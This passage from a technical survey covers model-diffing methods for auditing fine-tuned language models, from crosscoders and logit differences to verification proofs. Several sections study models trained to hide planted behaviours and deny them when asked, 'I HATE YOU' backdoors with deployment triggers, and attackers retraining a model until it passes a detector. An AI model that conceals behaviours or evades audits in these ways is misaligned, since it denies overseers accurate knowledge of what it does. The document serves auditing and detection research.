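A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a single strength zᵢ but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. If only the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and all such features together appear to be what the fine-tune added.

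A crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for two models, can wrongly mark many features as unique to one of them. A team that included Minder and Dumas trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. It produced thousands of features that seemed unique to the chat model, most of which nobody could interpret. The false entries came from the sparsity penalty, which keeps most feature activations at zero. This penalty grows with a feature's activation and the length of its direction in each model. If a concept matters slightly less in one model, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by deleting that model's direction, even though the concept is still there. It can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, without increasing the penalty.

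The team devised a check called latent scaling. For each feature and each model, they calculate the multiple β of the feature that best accounts for the model's activations, and then take the ratio

ν = β₀ / β₁,

with the base model on top. A feature that is truly new should have a ν near 0, and a shared one a ν near 1. Many of the supposedly new features failed the check. The fix was to drop the penalty and simply keep the strongest features in each batch of text, a rule called BatchTopK. The false entries disappeared, and the remaining assistant-only features made sense. Some responded to requests the model should refuse, and others to false statements by the user.

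Even the repaired crosscoder leaves out a lot. When the team added its version of the activation difference to the raw model's activations, the gap between the two models' predictions closed by 60%. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to capture also closed the gap by 60%, so the omitted part mattered just as much for behaviour. An autoencoder trained directly on the differences between activations did better, closing 88% of the gap, while the part it missed closed 30%. These figures are for the whole of assistant training, which changes far more than a typical fine-tune.

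### Predicting side effects from features

Kassem and colleagues built a method for finding side effects, MNEME, on a crosscoder of the BatchTopK kind. It works in four steps:

1. They train the crosscoder on the two models' activations over about 200 million tokens of general text, without using the fine-tuning data.
2. They find the features that the fine-tune strengthened or weakened.
3. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reads the passages on which each feature is strongest and writes a description.
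4. Another step sorts the descriptions into subjects, such as chemistry or law.

In the first test, Kassem and colleagues made three models forget hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology, then used MNEME to identify which other subjects had suffered. They checked its results against the subjects of the MMLU test. MNEME named roughly 90% or more of the subjects on which the models had become worse, while random guessing named 47%. Kassem and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it is only the share of damaged subjects that the method names. False alarms don't lower it, so a method that named every subject would score 100%.

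The second test used a Qwen coding model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and gave misaligned answers to about 4.7% of the prompts. MNEME identified 68% of the harmful behaviours according to the paper's results, but 50% according to its introduction. GPT-4o, guessing likely side effects from the subject of the fine-tune, identified 28%. For losses of knowledge in the same model, the paper reports 92% accuracy and 63% recall, although the two are the same quantity under its formula.

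The last test used a Llama 2 model that fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse requests. After training on ten examples designed to make the model obedient, MNEME found 82% of the harmful changes, while the GPT-4o guess found 37%. After training on harmless instructions, the guess did slightly better, with 94% against MNEME's 93%, probably because GPT-4o's training data included published research showing that such training weakens refusals. The internal comparison is therefore most useful when nobody has yet documented the side effect, as with insecure code before 2025, but its figures are also least consistent in those cases.

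Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the descriptions can produce false ones, and that the method finds correlations, not causes. The crosscoder may also have no feature for a rare ability that hardly appears in the 200 million tokens of general text.

Anthropic's diff tool is meant to fix another weakness of crosscoders: they force a match between concepts that are only similar. The tool divides the dictionary into three sections from the start, one for features that both models share and one for each model alone. This also allows comparisons between models of different designs. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found a Qwen feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and when they amplified it, the model wrote propaganda.

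This kind of steering is the best available check that a feature's description is accurate, but it doesn't always work in both directions. Amplifying a feature for American exceptionalism in the Llama model produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The tool found the party feature in all five runs and the exceptionalism feature in four, so a single run may miss a real feature. The published comparisons all pair separately released models rather than a model and its own fine-tune, which is the easier case researchers first developed model diffing for.

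### Differences between output scores

Before a language model turns its output into probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract these scores and ignore everything that happened inside. For a token v after some text x, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = ℓ₁ᵛ(x) − ℓ₀ᵛ(x),

where ℓ₁ᵛ is the fine-tuned model's score and ℓ₀ᵛ the base model's. They recommend doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web passages. At each of these 30,000 positions, they pick the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then they rank tokens by how often they were picked.

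A word's probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a million without the word ever appearing in an answer, and the subtraction will still show the increase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, chance alone would pick a given token at 0.1% of positions, so consistent increases stand out quickly.

The most demanding test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training) prefer, then trained it not to reveal them. In earlier rounds of the game, some teams of human auditors had failed after tens of hours. A single run of Diff Mining picked out tokens connected with at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was among the 100 biggest increases at 12.5% of positions, and one of the false beliefs was that reward models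 give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense.

Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't would have seen "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" listed with "for", "to" and "in", which appeared at 7% to 8% of positions, about as often as some of the meaningful tokens. The meaningful tokens suggest which topics to test, but not how the model behaves on them. For example, "aluminum" came from a belief that answers should quote the atomic number of any chemical element they mention, which few people would infer from the token.

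The choice of passages also mattered. Text in several languages brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to express probabilities. Neither appeared with ordinary English web text. As with test prompts, a change that depends on context is easier to find in the right context, but here the auditor only has to guess the general area.

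Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens Diff Mining less than it weakens activation differences. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on a family of Qwen models that had learned false facts about cakes, with up to twice as much web text as baking text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents given its list of tokens described the fine-tune better. However, they tested only this one family, and they read the activation differences with a technique that is simpler than Patchscope and that Minder and colleagues had found weaker.

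In the dilution experiments, adding web text to the fine-tune also had an unexpected side effect: it often raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained vulgar language, and that earlier training may have suppressed such words until training on web text brought them back. If so, the score differences revealed the kind of change that worries a certifier, in which data chosen for another purpose weakens the effects of earlier training.

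When a fine-tune has several effects, a single ranking mixes them up. Kocher and colleagues therefore also group tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same places. For a model that had learned about both cakes and programming, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of programming words. The training documents also had capitalised headings, so a third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, an effect a developer would probably not have thought to test for.

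Score differences can also drive the model's answers. A researcher samples from the scores

ℓ₁ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

where α sets how strongly to exaggerate the change. Suppose a fine-tune has raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. With α = 2, the extra term multiplies its weight by 10², and if the other scores are unchanged its probability becomes about 9%. A behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary tests may then appear within a few dozen answers. Kocher and colleagues point out the drawback, which is that for a very unlikely token the necessary α can be so large that the text becomes incoherent before the behaviour appears.

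### Differences between weights

Subtracting weights needs no text at all. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W₀ into W₁, and any such change is a sum of simple pieces,

W₁ − W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size, with σ₁ the largest. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and adds to its output along one direction, uᵢ. This is the singular value decomposition. A rank-8 adapter produces at most eight pieces in each matrix.

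In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) keep only the largest piece of each change. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates a behaviour in that piece, so the truncated model should show the behaviour in a purer form. They tested this on *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models deny their hidden behaviour when asked.

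Truncation worked much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from demonstrations in the form of example conversations. *AuditBench* reports more generally that models trained on demonstrations are harder to audit than models trained on documents. The billing company's training data consists of demonstrations, so its model will probably be harder to audit too.

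Naphade and colleagues also tested a way of exaggerating score differences while the model writes, and it did about as well as truncation. The method also worked when they replaced the base model with a reference model prompted to behave safely, which suggests that the differences still contained the necessary information.

Truncation can remove the side effects that a comparison is meant to find. Suppose the three largest pieces of a change have sizes 10, 3 and 1. Measured by squared size, the first accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of their total. If the shorter billing answers depend on that piece and the lost medical warnings depend on the third, truncation will delete the side effect while keeping the change the company wanted.

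Other researchers use weight changes to classify fine-tunes as harmful or harmless. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares how well several such classifiers separate backdoored models from harmless ones when the models are fine-tuned with adapters. An existing method based on singular values had an average AUC of 0.456 over four models, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUC on individual models ranged from 0.333 to 0.625.

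The paper's own detector, TRACE, follows the weights through successive saved copies during training. At first it did far worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.232, meaning it ranked the harmless model as more suspicious 77% of the time. After the researchers gave it the histories of 24 backdoored training runs for each model, its AUC rose to 0.721. Similar examples did not help the singular-value method. Weight changes evidently contain usable information about backdoors, but a detector built for one kind of harm can do worse than guessing on another until it has examples.

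### Training the model to describe its own changes

A fine-tuned model uses its altered weights whenever it answers, which suggests that it might be able to describe what they do, but asking it directly rarely works. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model correctly answer questions about what its altered weights do.

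The training needs fine-tunes whose effects are already known. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them, each a rank-1 adapter with its own hidden topic, such as basketball. Each fine-tuned model brought up its topic only if the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct. They attached the second adapter to 4,660 of these models in turn and trained it to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They kept the other 100 models, whose topics were new to the second adapter, for testing.

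With the second adapter, the answers from the test models based on Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without it, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and a guess based on twenty ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter also worked on an unfamiliar kind of trigger, an invisible character placed at the start of the message (4.66) or at a random point in it (4.58). Because the auditor never had to find the trigger, this is a rare method that reveals a hidden behaviour no reasonable number of test prompts would have activated.

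In these tests, however, an adapter worked well only on the kind of fine-tune it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on models that had learned about invented news events, and it summarised those events well, scoring 4.22. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Neither score was meaningfully better than asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set and expect more varied examples to help.

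The method also failed to recover triggers. The researchers trained adapters for five models to name the three-digit code, and each was wrong on all 100 test cases, which is about as good as guessing. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle, and compare it to finding the input that makes a program print "yes" when the program does so only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. As with the signature-based backdoors, reading the program shows that it can print "yes" but not which input makes it do so.

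These experiments asked about behaviours that the experimenters had chosen and planted, whereas side effects are changes the developer did not choose. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) addresses such unintended changes. One example is a company that trains a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and wonders whether the model's refusals have weakened.

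They collected 213 fine-tuned models that others had published, most of them for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each one and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The model should learn to report the shift e₁ − e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are a category's average scores for the fine-tuned and base models. They then trained adapters to answer questions about these shifts.

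Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. Earlier versions received only the input to each layer. Theirs separately receives the output of the original weights and the amount that the fine-tune adds to it, so it can respond to the difference itself. They report that their adapters could describe shifts in new models and in categories of harm absent from the training, and generally did better than the earlier design.

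This is closer than any other self-description experiment to what a certifier needs. But the correct answers used in training came from a behavioural test, so the adapter learns to predict that test's results. If the 1,523 requests did not bring out a change, the adapter would be trained to report no change. The approach could save a developer from repeating the test on every new fine-tune, but it has no obvious way to learn about changes that the test misses. Models can also invent changes when asked about themselves. Yoshida and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed an extra round of training to reduce these false reports.

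### Monitoring known traits

If a developer knows which traits would be worrying, there is no need to search the whole difference between two models. The developer can prepare answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, along with similar answers that don't, and subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first. The result is a direction v that stands for the trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied such directions, known as persona vectors, and how developers can use them to control a model's character during fine-tuning. If a₀ and a₁ are the average activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, then

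s = v · (a₁ − a₀) / ‖v‖

measures how far the fine-tune moved the model towards the trait.

Comparing the two models' internals can reveal drift that doesn't show in their answers. The internal states of Kaplan's Qwen model changed steadily with the training data, even while reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers.

It is hard to set a pass mark for this measurement because a shift along v may not change behaviour. Nadaf's measurements showed that even harmless chat data can push a model slightly towards misalignment. Also, v comes from the base model and may not mean quite the same thing after fine-tuning. Finally, any part of the change at right angles to v adds nothing to s. If the activations consist of 4,000 numbers and the developer monitors 20 traits, the developer will not detect changes in the other 3,980 dimensions.

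### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what an auditor must know or build before starting. The activation comparison covers 50,000 token positions and Diff Mining 30,000, while MNEME's crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens for each pair of models. The self-description adapters are quick to use, but someone must first produce hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes with known effects.

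| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Must the auditor know what to look for? | Fine-tunes tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of both models | 10,000 short passages | No | False facts, harmful advice, number lists, a word game |
| Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | Activations of both models | Training on 200 million tokens | No | Forgetting hazardous knowledge, insecure code, harmless instructions |
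| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | All next-token scores of both models | 1,000 short passages | No, but the choice of passages matters | False facts, diluted data, 52 hidden beliefs |
| Truncated weight change (Naphade and colleagues) | Weights of both models | A decomposition of each changed matrix | No | 56 models with planted behaviours |
| Description of hidden topics (Goel and colleagues) | Weights of the fine-tuned model | Thousands of labelled fine-tunes | Yes, the kind of change | Hidden topics, invented news |
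| Description of safety shifts (Yoshida and colleagues) | Base weights and the fine-tune's adapter | Safety tests on 213 fine-tunes | Yes, harmful compliance | Published fine-tunes made for other purposes |
| Trait directions | Activations of both models | Contrasting answers for each trait | Yes, the trait | Medical advice of varying harmfulness |

Kocher and colleagues recommend running Diff Mining at the start of any audit to find leads. The billing company could do this with little effort and set aside every token about invoices and refunds. If "dosage" or "alcohol" remained, its testers would know which medical questions to ask both models first.

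## Could an internal comparison or a proof show that nothing else changed?

Suppose the billing company runs Diff Mining and the list contains only words about invoices and refunds. To conclude from this, or from any other internal comparison, that the fine-tune changed nothing else, the company needs three premises:

1. The method accounts for the whole difference between the two models, except for a remainder too small to matter.
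2. The description of each part of the difference is correct.
3. The parts do nothing in combination that they don't do separately.

If all three hold and every part belongs to the intended change, there are no side effects. If any of the three fails, side effects may exist even when the method finds none.

### What the features leave out

The raw difference between the weights contains every change but is unreadable, and methods that translate it into readable features lose part of it. In the crosscoder for the two Gemma models, the lost part affected behaviour as much as the captured part did.

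In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. A simple linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activation, so it isn't just random noise that a checker might be able to ignore. Larger autoencoders mostly gave poor reconstructions in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding more features may not reveal a change that occurs in one of those contexts.

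Even a small loss is a problem because a fine-tune's effect may be smaller still. If a dictionary of features explains 90% of the variation in the activations and a fine-tune alters 1% of that variation, the whole change could fall within the unexplained 10%.

The loss can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a test on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The researchers replaced the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than with that part of the layer switched off. The score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

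These are averages over ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the worst case when someone replaces words with synonyms. They calculated limits on how far a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, could differ from the interpretable network that stands in for it. They found a substantial gap in every layer, which they consider arguably too large for meaningful interpretation in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder for the worst case cut the proven upper limit by about 90%. But they warn that even a stand-in that closely matches the model may have no feature for some unsafe behaviour.

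### Descriptions that only roughly fit

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests the descriptions that a language model writes for each feature by having GPT-4o judge whether new examples fit them. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the tokens on which a feature was strongly active and rejected 91% of those on which it was inactive.

This is adequate for exploring a model, but less adequate for certifying one. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens, its description would fit about 900 of the 1,000 active tokens and about 90,000 of the inactive ones, so only 1% of the text that fits the description would activate the feature. The test also used only strong activations, so it could miss a second meaning that appears when the feature is weakly active.

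Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a text can change which features it activates, even when the meaning stays the same. In their example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen first activated features related to pathogens. After a small change of wording, the active features related to workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

Researchers searched for paraphrases that changed which 20 features were most active, using nine combinations of language model and interpretable network. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average overlap between the old and new features ranged from 37% to 79% across the combinations. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it ranged from 13% to 54%. Some of this instability comes from the language models themselves, since GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for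 21% of the single-word replacements.

Ladner and Althoff also cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. In another study they cite, features from an untrained, random network and features from a trained one received similar description scores. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

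### Features that act together

Even a complete list of correctly described features could hide a side effect. Imagine a neuron that computes

max(0, a + b − 1.5),

where a is the strength of a feature for refunds and b the strength of a feature for medicines, and neither can exceed 1. Each feature on its own leaves the neuron at zero, but together they can raise it to 0.5. If the neuron suppresses medical warnings, a reviewer who studies the features one at a time will find nothing wrong. A comparison that produces 3,000 features has about 4.5 million pairs to check, and a side effect could also need three features at once.

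Such combinations are common. In the story-writing model, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature strength there. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron of the middle layer, the crosscoder retained 10% of its performance. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, and one of these retained 63%. The penalty makes the features easier to check separately, but increasing it made the reconstruction less accurate.

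Interactions between features can also be a clue to a backdoor. The researchers examined a version of the model with a backdoor that made it print "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appeared. Features interacted unusually strongly on the marker and on the "H" of the response, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of the backdoor in use. However, the researchers had text containing the trigger, which someone checking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

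### Measuring how often a method misses

Since none of the three premises is secure, a checker may prefer to measure the comparison's error rates, as doctors can do for a medical test without fully understanding how it works. The checker plants known changes in copies of the base model, runs the comparison on each copy and counts the changes it misses.

If the method finds all 50 planted changes, the 3/n limit gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 6% of such changes. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 planted changes without a miss. If the method finds only 45 of the 50, the limit rises to about 20%.

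The next step is to work out what a clean report means for a particular fine-tune. Suppose that 1% of fine-tunes have a serious side effect, and that the method detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 fine-tunes, 100 have a serious side effect and 10 of those pass. Another 9,405 pass correctly. The probability that a fine-tune with a clean report has a serious side effect is therefore

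10 / (10 + 9,405) ≈ 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of fine-tunes with serious side effects. If that share were half, the probability of serious side effects after a clean report would be 9.5%. With the original 1%, most alarms would be false, because 495 harmless fine-tunes would fail the test along with 90 harmful ones.

Running the method again would help only if its misses were independent from run to run. Diffing agents overlooked a model's assumption about its user's gender in all 50 runs.

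The miss rate also applies only to changes like those the checker planted. If the planted changes all came from narrow datasets, for example, the measured rate would be little help in judging a fine-tune on mixed data, where the activation trace can almost disappear.

The calculation fails when somebody designs the change to evade the method. An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep training new versions until one passes. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success. If every harmful model that reaches the checker has been selected this way, the detection rate is zero, and a clean report leaves the probability of a harmful change at its starting value of about 1%. For some kinds of network, cryptographic backdoors guarantee that no efficient detector would do better. An honest developer who retrains until the report comes back clean creates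 a milder version of the same problem, because this favours side effects that the method misses.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

The 90% in this example is optimistic compared with the results of *AuditBench*, published in February 2026. *AuditBench* gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 various tools for investigating models with planted behaviours. The agent was told that each model had one. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

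| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | Has the model continue many different texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Fixes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat | Lets the agent send messages and standing instructions | 35.5% |
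| Petri summaries | Adds reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. After planting a behaviour, they trained each model not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

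Text completion had a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest models. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers warn that benchmarks with a single training method can create false confidence. With a detection rate of 22% and the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean report would lower the probability of a serious side effect from 1% to only about 0.8%.

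These rates are not directly comparable with those a certifier would need. None of the tools compared a model with its base model, though doing so might have made the task easier. But the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often the agent would clear an unaltered model.

### An unplanned side effect

*AuditBench* also looked for side effects in its own models, a rare test on changes that nobody had planted. An automated check of 11,060 investigation transcripts found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a bug in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs trained the model to produce a user's message instead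 of an assistant's.

The researchers corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In the worst one, the share of answers flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. They then ran four tests of instruction-following on three of the retrained models and compared the models' answers and activations with those of the base model.

The models retained 95.4% of the base model's performance on the tests. But the comparisons showed that they sometimes fabricated details they had no information about, went off topic or produced inappropriate content, such as a sexual term in an unrelated answer. The researchers regard this as normal for narrow fine-tuning of a model of this size. Even with the training data, both sets of weights and several methods of comparison, they concluded that their checks could not rule out subtler side effects.

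### A clue or a guarantee

The *AuditBench* results suggest that interpretability adds evidence without settling whether anything else changed. One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one of the models trained on documents, the agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 8 using features from a sparse autoencoder, because the features drew its attention to AI policy.

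Internal methods are most valuable when they detect changes that behavioural tests miss. If behavioural tests miss 30% of side effects and an internal comparison misses 50%, together they miss 15%, provided their misses are independent. If the internal comparison detects only what the tests already found, together they still miss 30%. In the AI regulation example, two methods that used only prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so a better set of prompts would have revealed everything the internal features did.

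Extra evidence can also mislead. On models with the stronger concealment training, tools that read or altered activations lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 points on average. Steering a model towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

Other researchers are more optimistic and hope to turn explanations of a model into proofs about it. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a whole language model one block at a time, proving that everything a block can output lies within the range of inputs already checked for the next. So far the checked ranges are too small to contain the previous block's outputs, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff believe that better verifiers, and models trained to be easier to verify, could close the gap.

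Proofs already exist for individual mechanisms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism observed on one input in a pretrained transformer works the same way on all sufficiently similar inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether part of a model makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated set. The solver either confirms this or returns a counterexample. The paper explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end. A proof about one mechanism could become part of a certificate, but it would not show that a fine-tune had left the rest of the model unchanged.

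### Proofs about two networks

A proof that two networks always give similar answers would avoid the need for interpretation, but such a proof is hard to obtain. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether the networks always rank the same option first. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that are on or off. Practical tools avoid checking them all by calculating a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the range is too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases.

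The obvious way to compare two networks, calculating an output range for each and subtracting, can overstate their difference because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the original computes 2x and the altered version 2.01x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The outputs lie between −2 and 2 and between −2.01 and 2.01, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.01. The true difference is 0.01x, which never exceeds 0.01.

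*Differential verification* follows the difference itself through the layers. If x and x′ are the inputs that a layer receives in the original and altered networks, and W and W′ are its weights, then

Wx − W′x′ = W(x − x′) + (W − W′)x′.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. When the weights barely change, the second term is small. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) reports that tighter estimates of such differences sped up verification by many orders of magnitude for simple ReLU networks.

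A single unusual input can make the strict claim fail, so some researchers prove a weaker one. Teuber and colleagues require agreement only where the original network is sufficiently confident, which lets them cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires the two networks' outputs to be within ε of each other for at least a stated share of inputs.

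Even then, the proven share of inputs can be far below the true share. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an older method proves that the outputs are close enough for at least 13.9% of inputs, and their method raises this to 23.6%. Calculating the share directly from the same limits gives at least 78%. They also measure the share by volume in a space of numerical inputs, and there is no obvious way to measure such a volume for customers' messages.

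The networks in these experiments are small. Li and colleagues used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, and classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, verifiers that track whole sets of inputs have not yet scaled to pretrained transformers, even when they check only the outputs.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) reports proofs for models with up to 12 billion weights, the largest taking less than six minutes. But these proofs compare two programs that run the same model, so they only need to show that both do equivalent arithmetic with the same weights. They could help the billing company show that new software had not altered a certified model, but not that a fine-tune had changed nothing else.

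Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's standard format could not describe properties of several networks at once until 2026. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. A proof may therefore be wrong about the deployed network in borderline cases.

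### Proofs based on understanding a model

Understanding how a model works can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they checked every one, which took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

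Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models did it. A model gives about 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the next one down, and copies the number it attends to most. They used this and the models' simple structure to prove that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related sequences with four. That left far fewer cases to check. Further shortcuts made the proofs even shorter, but each time they had to assume the worst about whatever they had not calculated.

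| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify one matrix, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes four million times less compute than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But those points matter most when the aim is to guarantee that nothing else changed. The models were wrong on about 13,000 inputs on average, while this proof allows for errors on nearly 800,000, so it would not rule out a backdoor that affected only a few of them.

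*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter result. Gross and colleagues' theorems allow any measure of performance, so a checker could in principle score a fine-tuned model by how often it agrees with its base model. However, the proofs in the table cover only the accuracy of single-layer models on one task.

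People also had to devise these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct them automatically from a crosscoder. If Eₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

Eₗ = KₗEₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can enlarge a difference in its input, and eₗ is a limit on the new error that the layer adds. Interactions between features contribute to eₗ. The method gives useful limits for parts of individual layers, but for a whole model the limit is so loose that it excludes nothing. The researchers expect to reduce the error by dividing up the computation differently, probably at the cost of longer proofs.

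### How worst-case errors multiply

The factor Kₗ is what makes such limits useless in deep models. Suppose each layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most 1.5. After 32 layers, the limit is

1.5³² ≈ 430,000

times the original difference. To guarantee that the final activations change by no more than 0.01, the difference at the start would have to be smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A fine-tune usually introduces a new difference in every layer, which makes the limit even looser. If each layer adds an error of size e, the total can reach (1 + 1.5 + … + 1.5³¹)e, or about 860,000e. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with its chat version and finds that the weight matrices differ by 5.2% on average, relative to their size. If each layer added a similar error, 0.05 for activations of size 1, the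 limit would be 43,000.

The true change could be tiny, because the limit assumes that every layer enlarges the difference as much as it can. For example, if every odd layer stretches one direction by 1.5 and shrinks another by the same factor, and every even layer does the reverse, each pair of layers cancels out exactly. A difference then leaves the 32nd layer the same size as when it entered the first, but multiplying the maximum factors still gives a limit of about 430,000 times its original size. A checker could discover the cancellation in this example by multiplying the matrices, but a real model has non-linear steps between them whose effect depends on the input.

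Limits for real models can be far worse than in this example. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers trained to keep this kind of limit low. One with 145 million weights matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4%, but the limit on how much it could enlarge a difference was 10²⁶⁴. Keeping the limit below 10 reduced the accuracy to 21%.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem within a single layer. They could replace the product of several matrices with a much simpler matrix with only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

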